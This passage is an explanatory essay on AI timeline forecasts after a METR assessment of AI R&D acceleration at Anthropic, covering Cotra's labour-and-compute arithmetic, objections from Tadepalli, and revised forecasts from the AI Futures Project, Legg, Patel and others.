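Several forecasters revised their dates in November 2026 because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

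METR concluded that Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Scores for Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

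METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to combine it. METR took no payment, which makes its judgement more credible.

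In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, the same doubling would mean they are improving 2.5 times as fast.

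Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(*L* × *E*)

where *L* is labour and *E* is experimental compute. With *E* on its old trend, discovering methods *x* times as fast takes *x*² times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for *x*, to allow for uncertainty about AI's share, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.

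Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra therefore arrives at a very uncertain estimate of tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, and METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. In Cotra's formula, doubling *E* halves the labour required. Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of headcount or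 30% of their team's compute. By his calculation, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

That survey understates the total effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, and the researchers work at a different company. But Tadepalli's point about compute is strong. Compute could account for much of the acceleration even if nobody became ten times as productive.

### What forecasters expect now

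*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, presents the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, which use two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

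In August, the most optimistic version of the group's model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. METR's figures imply a speedup of about that size, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72. The group's new methods mostly put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate. That date deserves the least weight, because the old model had just failed badly and the group has not settled on an explanation.

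Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Minimal AGI as able to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also do things like invent scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Before METR's report came out, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He had already given 2028 as his average date for human-level AI in a 2011 blog post.

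Patel has revised his forecast less directly. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly next year. Such a system would have to learn on the job as well as people do or compensate for not doing so, so the new forecast implies that poor on-the-job learning will stop mattering at least two years earlier.

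| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
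| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

The forecasts in this table can't be meaningfully averaged because they are about different events. Averaging Legg's 50% with Erdil's 20%, for example, gives 35%, which isn't the probability of either event. The two forecasts may not conflict, because an AI that can do what most people do may still be worse than the best experts. The events in the table also require different abilities. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to master the tools of one profession and could practise on millions of scored experiments, whereas automating all white-collar work would require learning thousands of jobs for which no such practice exists.

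Some forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% on that assumption, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45%.

Forecasts of the same event can be compared. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI will surpass any human expert before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues call it likely. But several forecasters cite the same METR report, so their forecasts are not independent, and most of them will be wrong if the report is.

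Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts as much as differences of opinion do. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked when all occupations could be fully automated, they said 2116. Models can be just as sensitive to their settings. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the setting for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They have since preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

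### How faster research could shorten the wait

Tool mastery should benefit first from AI speeding up research, because researchers can copy software and score an agent's work in minutes. Only a further acceleration would bring forward the dates in the earlier extrapolation of time horizons, because its doubling time of 3.6 months comes from a period when AI was already speeding up research.

Automated research could help more with learning from one exposure, because it can test changes to a learning algorithm in thousands of small experiments. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier because the main ideas were already available. If efficient learning also depends on combining known ideas, persistent search might find it. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress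 but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at AI engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier. He doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". The agents' result, 15% of the gains from a human technique, supports Lambert's view for now, but systems that solve famous mathematical problems by combining ideas make Patel's hope more reasonable than it was a year ago.

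Cotra suggests that better agents might not need a new ability to handle long projects. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to split among several people, but a year-long software project usually consists of pieces that take a few weeks. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The approach also suits software better than museum work, where next month's work depends on how visitors respond to this month's.

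Experiments on such projects also take time, however fast the researchers work. Suppose developing an agent that can pursue goals for months would take six years at the old pace, with four years of research and two of waiting for real projects to finish. Doubling the speed of research would cut the total to four years, and making it ten times faster would cut the total only to 2.4.

Whether research keeps accelerating depends on a loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into stages. Better models do more research work, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because extra labour has little effect without enough compute to test ideas. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of that worry,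 but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. Some new methods may also show their value only in very large models, so small experiments would miss it.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli notes that even if AI research became fully automatic, an AI that is superhuman at it might still lack data on other kinds of work. METR's assessment of progress on well-specified tasks contains no evidence about how hard that obstacle would be to overcome.
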